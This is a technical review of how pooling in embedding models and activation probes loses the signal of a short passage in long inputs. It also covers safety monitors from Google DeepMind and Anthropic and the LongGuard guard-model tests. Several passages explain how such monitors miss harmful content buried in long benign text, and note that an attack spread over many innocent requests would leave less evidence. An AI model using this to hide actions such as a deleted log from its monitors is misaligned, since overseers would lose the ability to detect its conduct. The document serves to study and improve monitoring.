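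Real sentences have much in common, so the decline levels off. Gao and colleagues used the open embedding model bge-large to measure the distance between sentences from abstracts of scientific papers, and found an average of 0.505. At that distance, the formula gives an average cosine of 0.74 for ten sentences and 0.70 for a very long text.

But the average can be very good even when the pooled vector barely reflects one of the sentences. Suppose 999 turns of the transcript have the same vector and turn 600 is orthogonal to it. $C_{\text{mean}}$ is then 0.001, close to perfect, yet the cosine between turn 600 and the pooled vector is also only 0.001. Gao and colleagues conclude that pooling is faithful to a text whose sentences are alike, but this holds only for the text's typical sentences.

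The formula also applies more widely than they claim. For any vector $z$ of length 1, the average cosine with the sentences is $z \cdot \mu$, which can't exceed $\lVert\mu\rVert$. So no single vector, however a model produces it, can be closer to the sentences on average than their mean is. A different pooling rule can only move the vector closer to some sentences by moving it further from others. It could give turn 600 most of the weight, for example, but the model would have to identify that turn as important before pooling.

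To test the formula on real models, Gao and colleagues joined ten sentences into one text and encoded it directly. The sentences were consecutive, from different parts of one document, or random. Across five models and five collections of text, the rank correlation between the diversity of the sentences and their distance from the text's vector ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. The limit on $z \cdot \mu$ pushes every model toward a strong correlation, so we can infer little from this result about how these models pool.

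### How pooled texts crowd together

The second theorem concerns a whole collection. It starts with $n$ sentence vectors of length 1, averages each with $k$ others drawn at random, and compares the average distance between vectors before and after. Distance here means one minus the dot product. If the average distance was $D$ before pooling, the expected loss is

$$\Delta D = (1 - \alpha^2)\,\frac{D}{n}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n-1-k}{(k+1)(n-1)}$$

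Since $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as $k$ rises, the loss is always positive and grows with the number of sentences in each average. But it can never exceed $D/n$, which is 1% of the original distance in a collection of 100 vectors and 0.01% in one of 10,000. The loss is therefore small in large collections, although Gao and colleagues present it as proof that pooling inevitably collapses the space of vectors.

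The loss is so small because averaging shortens vectors, and one minus the dot product is a poor measure of distance between short vectors. Suppose 100 texts have orthogonal unit vectors, and each vector is replaced by the average of all 100. Every text then has the same vector, which has length 0.1 and a dot product with itself of 0.01. The measured distance between any two texts is therefore 0.99, even though their vectors are identical.

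Cosine divides by the lengths of the vectors, and this is where most of the crowding comes from. Let $s$ be the average cosine between two sentences in a large collection, and let each text be the mean of $m$ sentences drawn at random. Two such texts still have an average dot product of about $s$. But by the first theorem, their squared length has fallen from 1 to about $s + (1-s)/m$, so the cosine between them is roughly

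$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)/m}$$

For bge-large on scientific abstracts, $s$ is 0.495. The formula gives a cosine of 0.66 between texts of two sentences and 0.91 between texts of ten. If $s$ were 0, the cosine would stay at 0 for any $m$. The crowding therefore comes from what all the sentences share. Averaging cancels their differences, and dividing by the averaged vector's shorter length enlarges what they have in common. Gao and colleagues mention the shrinking lengths but argue this part only informally.

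This crowding need not harm a search, because a search engine could subtract the shared component from every vector, as a probe could in the earlier example with (10, 10). The loss described in the first theorem would remain. If ten sentence vectors are orthogonal and equally long after the subtraction, each has a cosine of 0.32 with their mean.

Crowding also seems to be a poor guide to quality. The average distance between sentences from the same abstracts was 0.231 with e5-large and 0.865 with all-mpnet, although Gao and colleagues describe the two models as broadly comparable in practical use.

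### Length or change of subject

Researchers have observed that the vectors of longer texts lie closer together, an effect known as length-induced embedding collapse. Attention acts as a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes from a signal and keeps its steady level. In a text, the rapid changes are the differences between tokens. One explanation for the collapse is that these differences vanish faster from layer to layer when the input is longer. If so, adjusting the softmax temperature should reduce the collapse.

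The explanation is incomplete, because a filter like this makes the tokens within one text alike, which doesn't by itself make different texts alike.

Older evidence suggests that length has some effect of its own. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) reports that text encoders represent an artificially lengthened text as if its meaning had changed, even when the lengthening should preserve it.

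Gao and colleagues instead blame changes of subject within a text, which they call semantic shift. To separate this effect from that of length, they built texts of two, five and ten sentences by repeating one sentence, joining it to the sentences that followed it, or joining it to random sentences from the same collection. Repetition wouldn't change a plain mean of sentence vectors, so any crowding it causes must come from how the model handles a longer input.

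With bge-large and scientific abstracts, the average distance between texts fell slowly when text was repeated and faster when consecutive sentences were joined. Joining random sentences reduced it about three times as much as repetition did. The order of these three effects was the same with two other models, both on the abstracts and on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. So length alone has some effect, but mixing subjects has a larger one at these lengths. Ten sentences are only a few hundred tokens, so we can't tell from this experiment which matters more at 100,000 tokens.

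Their retrieval results are harder to interpret. They searched for 1,000 of the original sentences and checked whether the top result was still the text built from that sentence. It nearly always was when the text only repeated the sentence. For texts made of consecutive sentences, the share of correct top results fell from about 72% with two sentences to 42% with ten. For texts made of random sentences, it fell from about 72% to 57%. Gao and colleagues claim that random mixing always does the most damage, but here it did less than joining consecutive sentences.

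The scoring also counts correct answers as errors. When each text consists of ten consecutive sentences, almost every sentence appears in ten texts, but only the text that begins with it counts as a match. Random mixing also puts each sentence into about ten texts. A search engine could return a text containing the query every time and still score only 10%. This can't happen under repetition, where only one text contains the query. The drop in scores therefore doesn't measure how much information pooling lost.

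Semantic shift is hard to separate from length because it multiplies the average distance between all pairs of sentences by the sum of the distances between neighbouring ones, and that sum grows with every added sentence. If all sentences are 0.5 apart, a text of ten sentences has a shift of 2.25 and a text of a hundred has a shift of 24.75. Comparisons of semantic shift can rule out length as a cause only when the texts have the same number of sentences. The first theorem depends on the average distance between pairs, not on the order of the sentences.

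In ordinary documents the two causes usually occur together, because longer texts contain more different sentences. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If variety is the problem, it makes sense to split a text where the subject changes. Gao and colleagues built a tool that starts a new passage when the next sentence would push the shift above a threshold. With passages of about three sentences, its breaks matched the paragraph breaks in scientific abstracts with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.47, compared with 0.25 for passages of fixed length. They didn't test whether this improved retrieval. In a transcript, the tool might not detect a change of subject when a log is deleted among routine file operations.

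### Why averaging works in fine-tuned encoders

Some of the best embedding models use mean pooling, even though averaging can lose a lot of detail. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation by examining the information that the mean discards. For example, a text with token vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) has the same mean as a text whose two token vectors are both (1, 0), even though only the first text's vectors are spread out.

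They measure this loss with the score

$$(1 - d_\mu)\, d_\Sigma$$

where $d_\mu$ is the distance between the two texts' means and $d_\Sigma$ is the distance between the spreads of their tokens, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is high when the means are close but the spreads differ. In the example, $d_\mu$ is 0 and $d_\Sigma$ is 0.25, so the score is 0.25.

Hara and colleagues computed the average score over all pairs of 1,000 Wikipedia texts. They compared general language models with versions given contrastive fine-tuning, which pulls the embeddings of related texts together and pushes others apart. BERT scored 0.396, while two embedding models built on it, E5 and GTE, scored 0.029 and 0.018. Fine-tuning lowered the score for seven of the eight embedding models. The exception, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, scored 0.313, compared with 0.242 for the model it was built on.

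This happens because the tokens of a text lie much closer to their mean in the fine-tuned models. Hara and colleagues proved that the score must be small when the tokens' spread is small relative to the length of their mean. They suggest that contrastive training encourages this clustering because its loss depends only on the pooled vector. In GTE, the tokens' earlier differences had almost no influence in the last layer.

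This weakens the low-pass explanation, since convergence of the tokens within a text can accompany better embeddings. It doesn't show that the pooled vector keeps everything in the text. If the layers have already made the tokens alike, pooling loses little, but detail may have been lost in the layers. For example, a model that gave every token of every text the same vector would get a perfect score of 0.

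Among the twelve models, those with lower scores tended to do better on a benchmark of 41 embedding tasks (rank correlation −0.68). However, four of the twelve had no contrastive fine-tuning, which could explain both their higher scores and their weaker results.

The study also doesn't test long documents, and its examples are single sentences. The limit from the first theorem holds for any single vector, so it applies to fine-tuned models too. Their success shows that one vector can represent the gist of a short text well, which is much easier than preserving turn 600 of a long conversation.

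### Several vectors per document

The main remedy is to keep more than one vector for each document. In late interaction, which the retrieval model ColBERT introduced, the model stores a vector for every token and compares documents with the query by

$$S(q, d) = \sum_i \max_j\; q_i \cdot d_j$$

Only the best match for each query vector $q_i$ among the document vectors $d_j$ contributes to the score. In the example of a hundred orthogonal sentences, keeping one vector per sentence raises the score of an exact match from 0.10 to 1, and the other 99 sentences can't lower it. Keeping more vectors also gives unrelated documents more chances of a good match, but the largest of 100 random cosines in 1,024 dimensions is typically about 0.08, far below 1.

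According to *EigenLI* (2026), models with several vectors per document can outperform much larger single-vector models in several domains. The extra vectors take more storage, so some recent designs look for a compromise. *FLINT* (Handa, Arabzadeh and Zaharia, 2026) compresses each query and each document into the same fixed number of vectors. Each vector comes from its own learned attention query, so each is a different weighted average of the tokens. When Handa and colleagues added stacks of self-attention layers to this pooling step, the document vectors collapsed completely.

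The table shows their results with the language model ModernBERT. The scores are NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. BEIR has mostly short queries, CRUMB has complex requests, TREC-ToT has half-remembered descriptions of things people want to find again, and BrowseComp+ has difficult research questions. Index size and response time are for the 6.4 million documents of TREC-ToT.

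| Vectors per document | BEIR | CRUMB | TREC-ToT | BrowseComp+ | Index size | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.449 | 0.158 | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.48 GB | 24 ms |
| 16 | 0.510 | 0.190 | 0.092 | 0.083 | 3.8 GB | 40 ms |
| 32 | 0.530 | 0.205 | 0.147 | 0.105 | 7.5 GB | 51 ms |
| 64 | 0.531 | 0.217 | 0.164 | 0.108 | 15 GB | 102 ms |
| One per token | 0.534 | 0.184 | 0.155 | 0.135 | 70 GB | 8,708 ms |

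Thirty-two vectors score almost as well on BEIR as one per token and take about a ninth of the storage. The gap between one vector and 16 is less reliable, because Handa and colleagues used an existing single-vector model but trained the others themselves. The single-vector model also scored slightly higher than 32 vectors on CRUMB's clinical task (0.297 against 0.285). The queries in these tests are often long, so the gains may come as much from representing the queries better as from representing the documents better.

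In *ItColBERT* (2026), dividing 10,000 long Italian documents into passages raised NDCG@10 by 0.06 over a version that read only the first 512 tokens of each. The number of vectors rose from about 5 million to 30 million, and the run took 6.7 times as long and needed about six times the memory. Some of the gain must come from text that the 512-token version never read, so it doesn't isolate what pooling loses.

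Storing a vector for every part of an image takes far more space than storing one for the whole image. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which covers searches over images of document pages, reports 3.8 GB of storage for a single-vector model and 8,789 GB for one with late interaction. *Query-Aware Token Budgeting for Efficient Late-Interaction Visual Document Retrieval* (2026) describes a way to keep most of this data out of fast storage. A first search uses about 11 pooled vectors per page to make a shortlist, and a second compares the query with all of the original vectors, about 350 per page, for the pages on it. The pooled vectors add 3% to the total number stored, but the first search handles 32 times fewer vectors than it would with the originals. The second search can't recover a page that missed the shortlist because pooling hid the relevant detail.

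*EigenLI* reports that clustering works best among methods that shrink an index without further training. Clustering groups similar vectors and replaces each group with its mean. By the first theorem, this loses little when the vectors in a group are alike, because their mean stays close to each of them. But the usual clustering methods can still merge a lone unusual vector into a group. Ward's method, for instance, merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the total squared distance from the group means. Merging two groups of 500 vectors with a squared distance of 0.01 between their means adds 2.5. Merging a single orthogonal vector into one of those groups adds only about 2, so Ward's method would make that merger first.

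Storing one vector per passage is cheaper than storing one per token, but then each passage needs enough context. Three approaches handle this differently.

- Late chunking runs the whole document through the model and then pools the token vectors of each passage, so that each passage can draw on its surroundings.
- *Improving Long-Context Retrieval with Multi-Prefix Embedding* (2026) places an end marker after each passage and uses the vector at that marker, which can draw on everything before it. With a model of 0.6 billion parameters, this matched or beat both single vectors and independently encoded passages on most of the benchmarks tested.
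- *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) encodes passages independently and then combines their vectors into one. This keeps passages from mixing inside the model and needs no extra storage, but the final vector is subject to the same limit as any other.

Only the first two would let the vector for turn 600 reflect a request in turn 598 if the two turns were in separate passages.

Storage is less of an obstacle for a monitor than for a search engine, which has to keep its vectors for future queries. A monitor can score a transcript's vectors as the model produces them and then discard them, but it needs a rule for combining thousands of scores into one verdict.

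## Combining token scores in activation probes

A probe can score each of the transcript's 100,000 tokens, but these scores must be combined into one verdict. Averaging them loses the signal from a short passage, just as averaging embeddings does. For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. To avoid this loss, several recent designs rely on the highest scores instead. This recovers short passages but can raise more false alarms as the input grows.

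### From activations to scores

A linear probe takes the activation $a_j$ of token $j$ at some layer of the language model and computes a score:

$$s_j = \theta \cdot a_j + b$$

Training sets the vector $\theta$ and the number $b$. After pooling, the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability. A pooled score of 8 becomes 99.97%, 0 becomes 50% and −2 becomes 12%.

The language model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one of its probes on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 8 billion parameters would need about 16 billion operations per token.

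Training examples usually have one label for the whole text, so the pooling rule also affects what the probe learns. All tokens contribute equally to each training step with the mean, but only the highest-scoring token contributes with the maximum.

### The pooling rules

Seven rules cover most of the published designs.

- The mean is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$, where $n$ is the number of tokens.
- The last-token rule uses only $s_n$.
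- Softmax pooling is a weighted mean, $\sum_j w_j s_j$, in which each weight $w_j$ is proportional to $\exp(s_j/\phi)$. A high temperature $\phi$ makes it behave like the mean, a low one like the maximum.
- Attention pooling is also a weighted mean, but a second learned vector $q$ sets the weights, in proportion to $\exp(q \cdot a_j)$.
- The maximum is $\max_j s_j$.
- The exponential moving average updates a running value after each token, $m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)\, m_{j-1}$. The highest value it reaches is the score of the text.
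- The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every window of $w$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average, $\max_t \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} s_j$.

The windows in the last rule group only the scores. The language model still reads the whole transcript, so the activations in turn 600 can reflect a request in turn 598. That might not be possible if the monitor split the text instead.

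Suppose 50 consecutive tokens in turn 600 score +8 and all other tokens score −2. The mean is then

$$\frac{50 \cdot 8 - 2(n-50)}{n} = \frac{500}{n} - 2$$

The mean score reaches zero at 250 tokens and is negative for longer transcripts. It is −1.995 for the 100,000-token transcript and −2 for the harmless twin, where every token scores −2. Differences in subject between harmless transcripts would probably change the mean by more than 0.005.

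The table compares the rules at three lengths. The last column is for a harmless 100,000-token transcript in which one stray token scores +8.

| Pooling rule | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens | One stray token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Last token | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Softmax, $\phi = 1$ | 8.0 | 7.2 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Softmax, $\phi = 5$ | 0.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
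| Maximum | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Rolling means of 10 tokens | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | −1.0 |
| Rolling means of 40 tokens | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | −1.8 |

Softmax pooling depends heavily on the temperature $\phi$. The score turns negative at about 1,500 tokens when $\phi = 5$, the value McKenzie and colleagues used, but stays positive up to 4.4 million tokens when $\phi = 1$. Attention pooling would give the same results as softmax with $\phi = 1$ if the vector $q$ produced the same gap of 10 between relevant and ordinary tokens.

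Only the rolling means score the relevant passage at 8 and keep the stray token below zero, provided the window is short enough. With a 100-token window, the best window holds 50 relevant and 50 ordinary tokens and scores 3. With a 250-token window, the score is 0, as it is for the mean at that length, because the ordinary tokens' negative scores cancel the relevant tokens' positive ones.

### False alarms from a maximum

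Every additional window gives a harmless transcript another chance to exceed the threshold. If each window does so independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm in $m$ windows is

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

If each harmless window independently has a probability $p = 0.01\%$ of exceeding the threshold, the chance that at least one does is 9.5% for 1,000 windows and 63% for 10,000. To keep that chance at 1% for 1,000 windows, the monitor would need a higher threshold, which a single harmless window exceeds only 0.001% of the time. It would then miss weaker positive cases.

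Real windows aren't independent. Neighbouring ones may share most of their tokens, and a harmless conversation about network security might trigger false alarms in many windows while one about cooking triggers none. If all the windows of a conversation always erred together, the false-alarm rate would stay at 0.01% whatever the length. Real rates usually lie between that and the rate for independent windows, so only a test on long harmless inputs can show how much taking the maximum raises the false-alarm rate.

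### Google DeepMind's test on very long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues ran such a test in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which Google DeepMind published in January 2026. Their probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on about 3,200 prompts, none of them long, and set the thresholds using other short prompts. For each design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on the prompts used to set the thresholds.

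To make long harmless prompts, they added whole code repositories before or after ordinary coding requests, bringing the average length to more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last repository. The table gives the results in per cent. Short false alarms are those on ordinary coding prompts. The Gemini models in the last three rows are prompted classifiers, which read the input as text along with instructions for judging it.

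| Probe or classifier | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 13.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention, with maxima in use | 8.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 44.0 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 82.1 |
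| Attention in rolling windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.7 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The mean probe misses almost every long attack, and the attention probe misses seven out of eight. The paper describes the attention probe in one place as over-triggering on long inputs, but its table shows no false alarms on them. The misses are consistent with attention dilution. If the added code received as much weight per token as the text already around the request, a request with 90% of the weight in a 1,000-token input would have about 1% in a 900,000-token input.

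The linear probes show most directly that pooling causes the loss. Kramár and colleagues train the moving-average probe in the same way as the mean probe and change the pooling rule only after training. The mean probe misses 99.1% of long attacks and the moving-average probe misses 1.7%, so the token scores must have registered the attacks before averaging hid them. Kramár and colleagues selected the best version for each rule separately, so the two results may come from different random starting points. The attention probe also detects more long attacks when maxima replace its weighted mean. It misses none, but it raises false alarms on 44% of harmless long prompts.

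Their MultiMax design has several heads, each with its own value vector $v_h$, and adds up the highest value that each head finds:

$$\sum_h \max_j\; v_h \cdot y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation of token $j$ after a small neural network has transformed it. Each head's maximum can come from a different token, so the sum may combine evidence from unrelated parts of the prompt. One version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

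For further work they selected a probe that applies attention only within windows of ten tokens:

$$\max_t\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \exp(q \cdot y_j)\; v \cdot y_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \exp(q \cdot y_j)}$$

This is the formula for one head, and the default is ten heads. The weights in each window sum to one, so text outside it can't reduce the weight on a relevant token. This probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and had 1.2% false alarms. The percentages in most rows fit a test set of 231 long attacks and 812 harmless long prompts, so the probe seems to have missed 7 attacks and raised 10 false alarms. It filters out stray tokens less well than a plain rolling mean, because a token with a large enough attention weight can almost alone determine its window's score.

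The false-alarm formula for independent windows greatly overestimates this probe's false alarms on long prompts. If the short prompts averaged 1,000 tokens, the long ones were 900 times as long. Given the probe's 0.7% false-alarm rate on short prompts, the formula predicts that almost all the long ones would trigger it, but only 1.2% did. The false alarms on short prompts probably come from a few requests that resemble attacks, and the added code seldom produces high scores. MultiMax with 20 heads had a similar false-alarm rate on short prompts, 1.1%, but 82% on long ones, so results on short inputs aren't enough to predict how a maximum will behave on long ones.

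The threshold may partly explain both kinds of failure. The highest of 900,000 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 1,000, so a threshold chosen on short prompts is likely to be too low for the maximum score on long ones. A higher threshold might have fixed some of the designs with many false alarms, especially those that missed no long attacks. Kramár and colleagues also repeated the selection with misses counting a fifth as much, which favours higher thresholds. The rolling-window probe then missed 10.0% of long attacks and 16.7% of short ones, with 0.4% false alarms on long prompts. The attention probe missed 92% of long attacks.

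The test also especially suits maxima because each long attack consists of one harmful request and a large amount of unrelated code, much like the transcript with one bad turn. If an attacker spread a project over hundreds of requests that were each innocent on their own, any ten-token window would contain much less evidence of the attack.

### Long training data and larger classifiers

An attention probe can handle long inputs if it was trained on them. Kramár and colleagues trained one on both short and long prompts, and it missed 1.3% of long attacks with 1.2% false alarms. These percentages don't give whole numbers of prompts at the test-set sizes that fit the other rows, so they may have tested this probe on somewhat different data. That could explain small differences between this probe and the rolling-window probe, but the improvement from 87.9% is far too large to come from that alone.

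Training with long prompts cost 22 times as much as training with short prompts alone. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit into the processors' memory, so the software had to keep moving them in and out. This expense arises only once for a finished probe, but it becomes a serious burden for anyone training hundreds of versions or comparing many designs.

Another good probe came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score well. It started from an attention probe, generated about 2,500 designs, and began using maxima without being told to. The final design uses both the highest and the lowest value of each feature. Kramár and colleagues describe this probe as trained only on short inputs, which is true of its weights, but the scores used to guide the search included errors on long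 prompts. The result is therefore weaker evidence that a design can generalise from short inputs to long ones.

Among the prompted classifiers, only the smallest, Flash Lite, did much worse on long inputs than on short ones. Flash and Pro missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones. Some language models can therefore handle a million tokens as one input, but the larger models cost over 10,000 times as much to run as the selected probe.

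### Anthropic's sliding windows

If a monitor has to stop an answer while the model is still writing, it can't wait for all the tokens. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that makes a new prediction at every token and flags the exchange if any prediction is high enough. In effect, this takes the maximum over all positions.

Cunningham and colleagues train the probe on the mean score of the last 16 tokens to keep single tokens from triggering it. When running the probe, they replace this mean with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number instead of the last 16 scores. Kramár and colleagues point out that attention pooling can also run token by token. Each head only needs to store the weighted sum so far and the total weight.

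Training such a probe raises a problem with labels. Two exchanges may start with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful and the other doesn't. If every position had to predict the label of its whole exchange, the shared paragraph would count as harmful in one and harmless in the other, and training would push its score towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each position by the exponential of its averaged score:

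$$\sum_t w_t\, \ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the mean score of the 16 tokens up to position $t$, $y$ is the label of the exchange, $\ell$ is the usual classification error and $\tau$ is a temperature, set to 1. In a harmful exchange, a position that scores −2 counts about 1/22,000 as much as one that scores 8, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no increase in the loss. In a harmless exchange, any high score gets a large weight and a large penalty. Softmax pooling would instead combine the scores first and compute a single error from the result.

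They compared versions of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from the model. Every version refused 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. The 16-token averaging and the weighted error each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it the most. The best probe, which read all layers, let about 1.4% of the attacks through. The exchanges had at most 20,000 tokens, so this result doesn't extend to the lengths in the Gemini study.

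Anthropic also found a way to limit the effect of false alarms caused by taking the maximum token score. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate language model reads the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the second model's. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the second model, but the full system would have refused only 0.05%. Extra false alarms on long inputs therefore mostly use computing time and seldom affect users, provided the second model can handle the length.

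### Averaging the highest windows

A window of 16 tokens may still score high because a harmless text uses technical vocabulary. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried to make the probe look for more support. In training, their method, SC-TopK, averages the eight highest of the 16-token means:

$$z = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t \in T_K} \bar z_t, \qquad K = 8$$

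where $T_K$ is the set of positions at which those eight windows end. He and colleagues say that this effectively requires several windows to agree. Strictly, it only encourages agreement, because one extremely high window can make up for seven low ones.

The overlap between windows weakens the rule further. A window ends at every token, so the top eight windows can be neighbours that together cover only 23 tokens. Suppose one token scores +150 and all others score −2. Each of the 16 windows that contain this token has a mean of 7.5, so the top eight also average 7.5. If the windows didn't overlap, only one would contain the token, and the top eight would average −0.8. The formula therefore protects against a single extreme token no better than one 16-token window does. It may still help in training, because it bases each step on at least 23 tokens, whereas a softmax over windows can concentrate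 on a single window.

The second part of SC-TopK is a penalty on uneven scores in harmless exchanges:

$$\frac{\sum_t p_t\, (\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the window scores with the same weights $p_t$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The weights are largest for high-scoring windows, so the penalty mainly discourages isolated peaks. Applying it to harmful exchanges as well made detection worse in most comparisons. He and colleagues explain that real evidence may be scattered, for instance when a harmful request is followed much later by more detail.

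They measured detection with a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The table shows the scores on chemical-weapons requests as percentages, with the standard deviation across training runs.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in rolling windows | 70.1 ± 1.1 | 68.0 ± 0.4 | 72.4 ± 0.8 |
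| Anthropic's sliding windows | 78.9 ± 1.1 | 73.5 ± 1.0 | 76.4 ± 0.2 |
| Average of top eight windows | 81.0 ± 2.8 | 75.5 ± 0.9 | 77.6 ± 1.2 |
| Average of top eight, with penalty | 81.7 ± 2.6 | 76.2 ± 0.3 | 78.1 ± 0.9 |

The gain over Anthropic's method is between 1.7 and 2.8 points, and for Llama it is about the size of the variation between runs. Elsewhere the paper reports gains of 4.0, 7.9 and 1.6 points on the chemical tests without explaining the discrepancy. The choice of activations mattered more. Using the output of the feed-forward layers instead of the token vectors that pass from layer to layer improved the chemical results by 6.6 to 12 points.

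The exchanges about weapons averaged around 3,000 tokens. On a more general set of short exchanges, about 300 tokens each, SC-TopK was still slightly better than Anthropic's method but up to 1.4 points behind the best alternative. He and colleagues suggest this is because short texts leave less room for sustained evidence and the labels in this set follow looser definitions. They also report that SC-TopK still makes errors on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where many windows can agree on the wrong answer.

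### Where the mean and attention do better

The short exchanges came from McKenzie and colleagues, who had reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Google DeepMind. They trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, and compared six pooling rules. Attention, softmax and the mean did best, while the last token did consistently badly. The maximum and the maximum of 40-token rolling means came close to the best rules only on a set of medical texts, where single words may reveal the stakes.

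McKenzie and colleagues used no inputs longer than 4,000 tokens. Their labels often depended on the whole conversation, which they give as the likely reason for their result. A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose token scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 in ordinary conversations and around 0.2 in high-stakes ones. Over 400 tokens, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the two kinds of conversation are four standard deviations apart. The maximum separates them less well because it ignores nearly all of the evidence. The highest score is typically about 3.0 in ordinary conversations and 3.2 in high-stakes ones, and it varies by about 0.4, so the gap is only half a standard deviation.

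Some individual examples still show the weaknesses of weighted means. The attention probe gave instructions for harassing people a lower score when they came after a request for a travel itinerary. In another text, the word "jammer" had the highest value, but the probe put most of its attention weight on "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes. The word "emergency" in a harmless question about a food delivery also triggered the probe, which is a mistake one would expect from a maximum.

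Other results on shorter texts agree with those of McKenzie and colleagues. Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on public datasets for tasks such as recognising the subject of a news article, with training and test texts of the same kind. Attention pooling was at or near the top, with a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for the rolling-window version. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, averaged the activations over each model answer and predicted whether a guard model would classify it as unsafe, reaching AUROCs of 0.965 and 0.886 on two datasets. The mean may lose little here because an unsafe answer often contains harmful material from beginning to end.

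In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues used probes to predict the later behaviour of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Average and last-token pooling gave almost random predictions, while max pooling reached an AUROC of up to 0.95. Perhaps a few moments in the reasoning carry most of the information about what the model will do. They also found that changes in the scores over time, including their trend and volatility, separated the outcomes better than a single prediction did.

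Text length and how widely the evidence is spread explain most of these disagreements. In the example with scores of 8 and −2, the mean is positive only if relevant tokens make up more than a fifth of the text. A 50-token request meets that condition in a 200-token message but not in a long transcript, whereas a medical consultation can meet it at any length. The mean therefore works well for detecting properties of a whole text, but it becomes useless for detecting a passage of fixed size as the surrounding text grows.

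For the deleted log, the evidence favours rolling windows or attention trained on long inputs. A monitor that also has to detect slight evasiveness in every turn could compute both the mean and the windowed maximum from the same scores with almost no extra computation. Each rule would need its own threshold, and if each alone flagged 1% of harmless transcripts, the two together could flag up to 2%.

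## Guard models that read the whole input

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It reads instructions and the transcript, then writes its verdict. It relies on attention to gather the evidence, so there is no separate pooling rule for a designer to replace. The larger Gemini models in the previous section handled 900,000 tokens, but most guard models are much smaller, and their developers train and test them mainly on short texts.

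*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether harmless text around a harmful passage makes guards miss it.

### Surrounding a passage with filler, or repeating it

Two sets of long texts were built from short prompts and answers that 17 safety benchmarks label as safe or unsafe. In the filled set, each sample sits somewhere within Wikipedia text, and the total length ranges from 256 to 32,768 words. In the repeated set, each text consists entirely of copies of a single unsafe sample, at the same lengths.

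Average recall (the share of unsafe texts that a guard flags) fell from 76% on the shortest texts to 25% on the longest in the filled set, and from 85% to 68% in the repeated set. These averages cover 13 guards, which the paper counts as 15 because it lists two of them at both a strict and a lenient setting.

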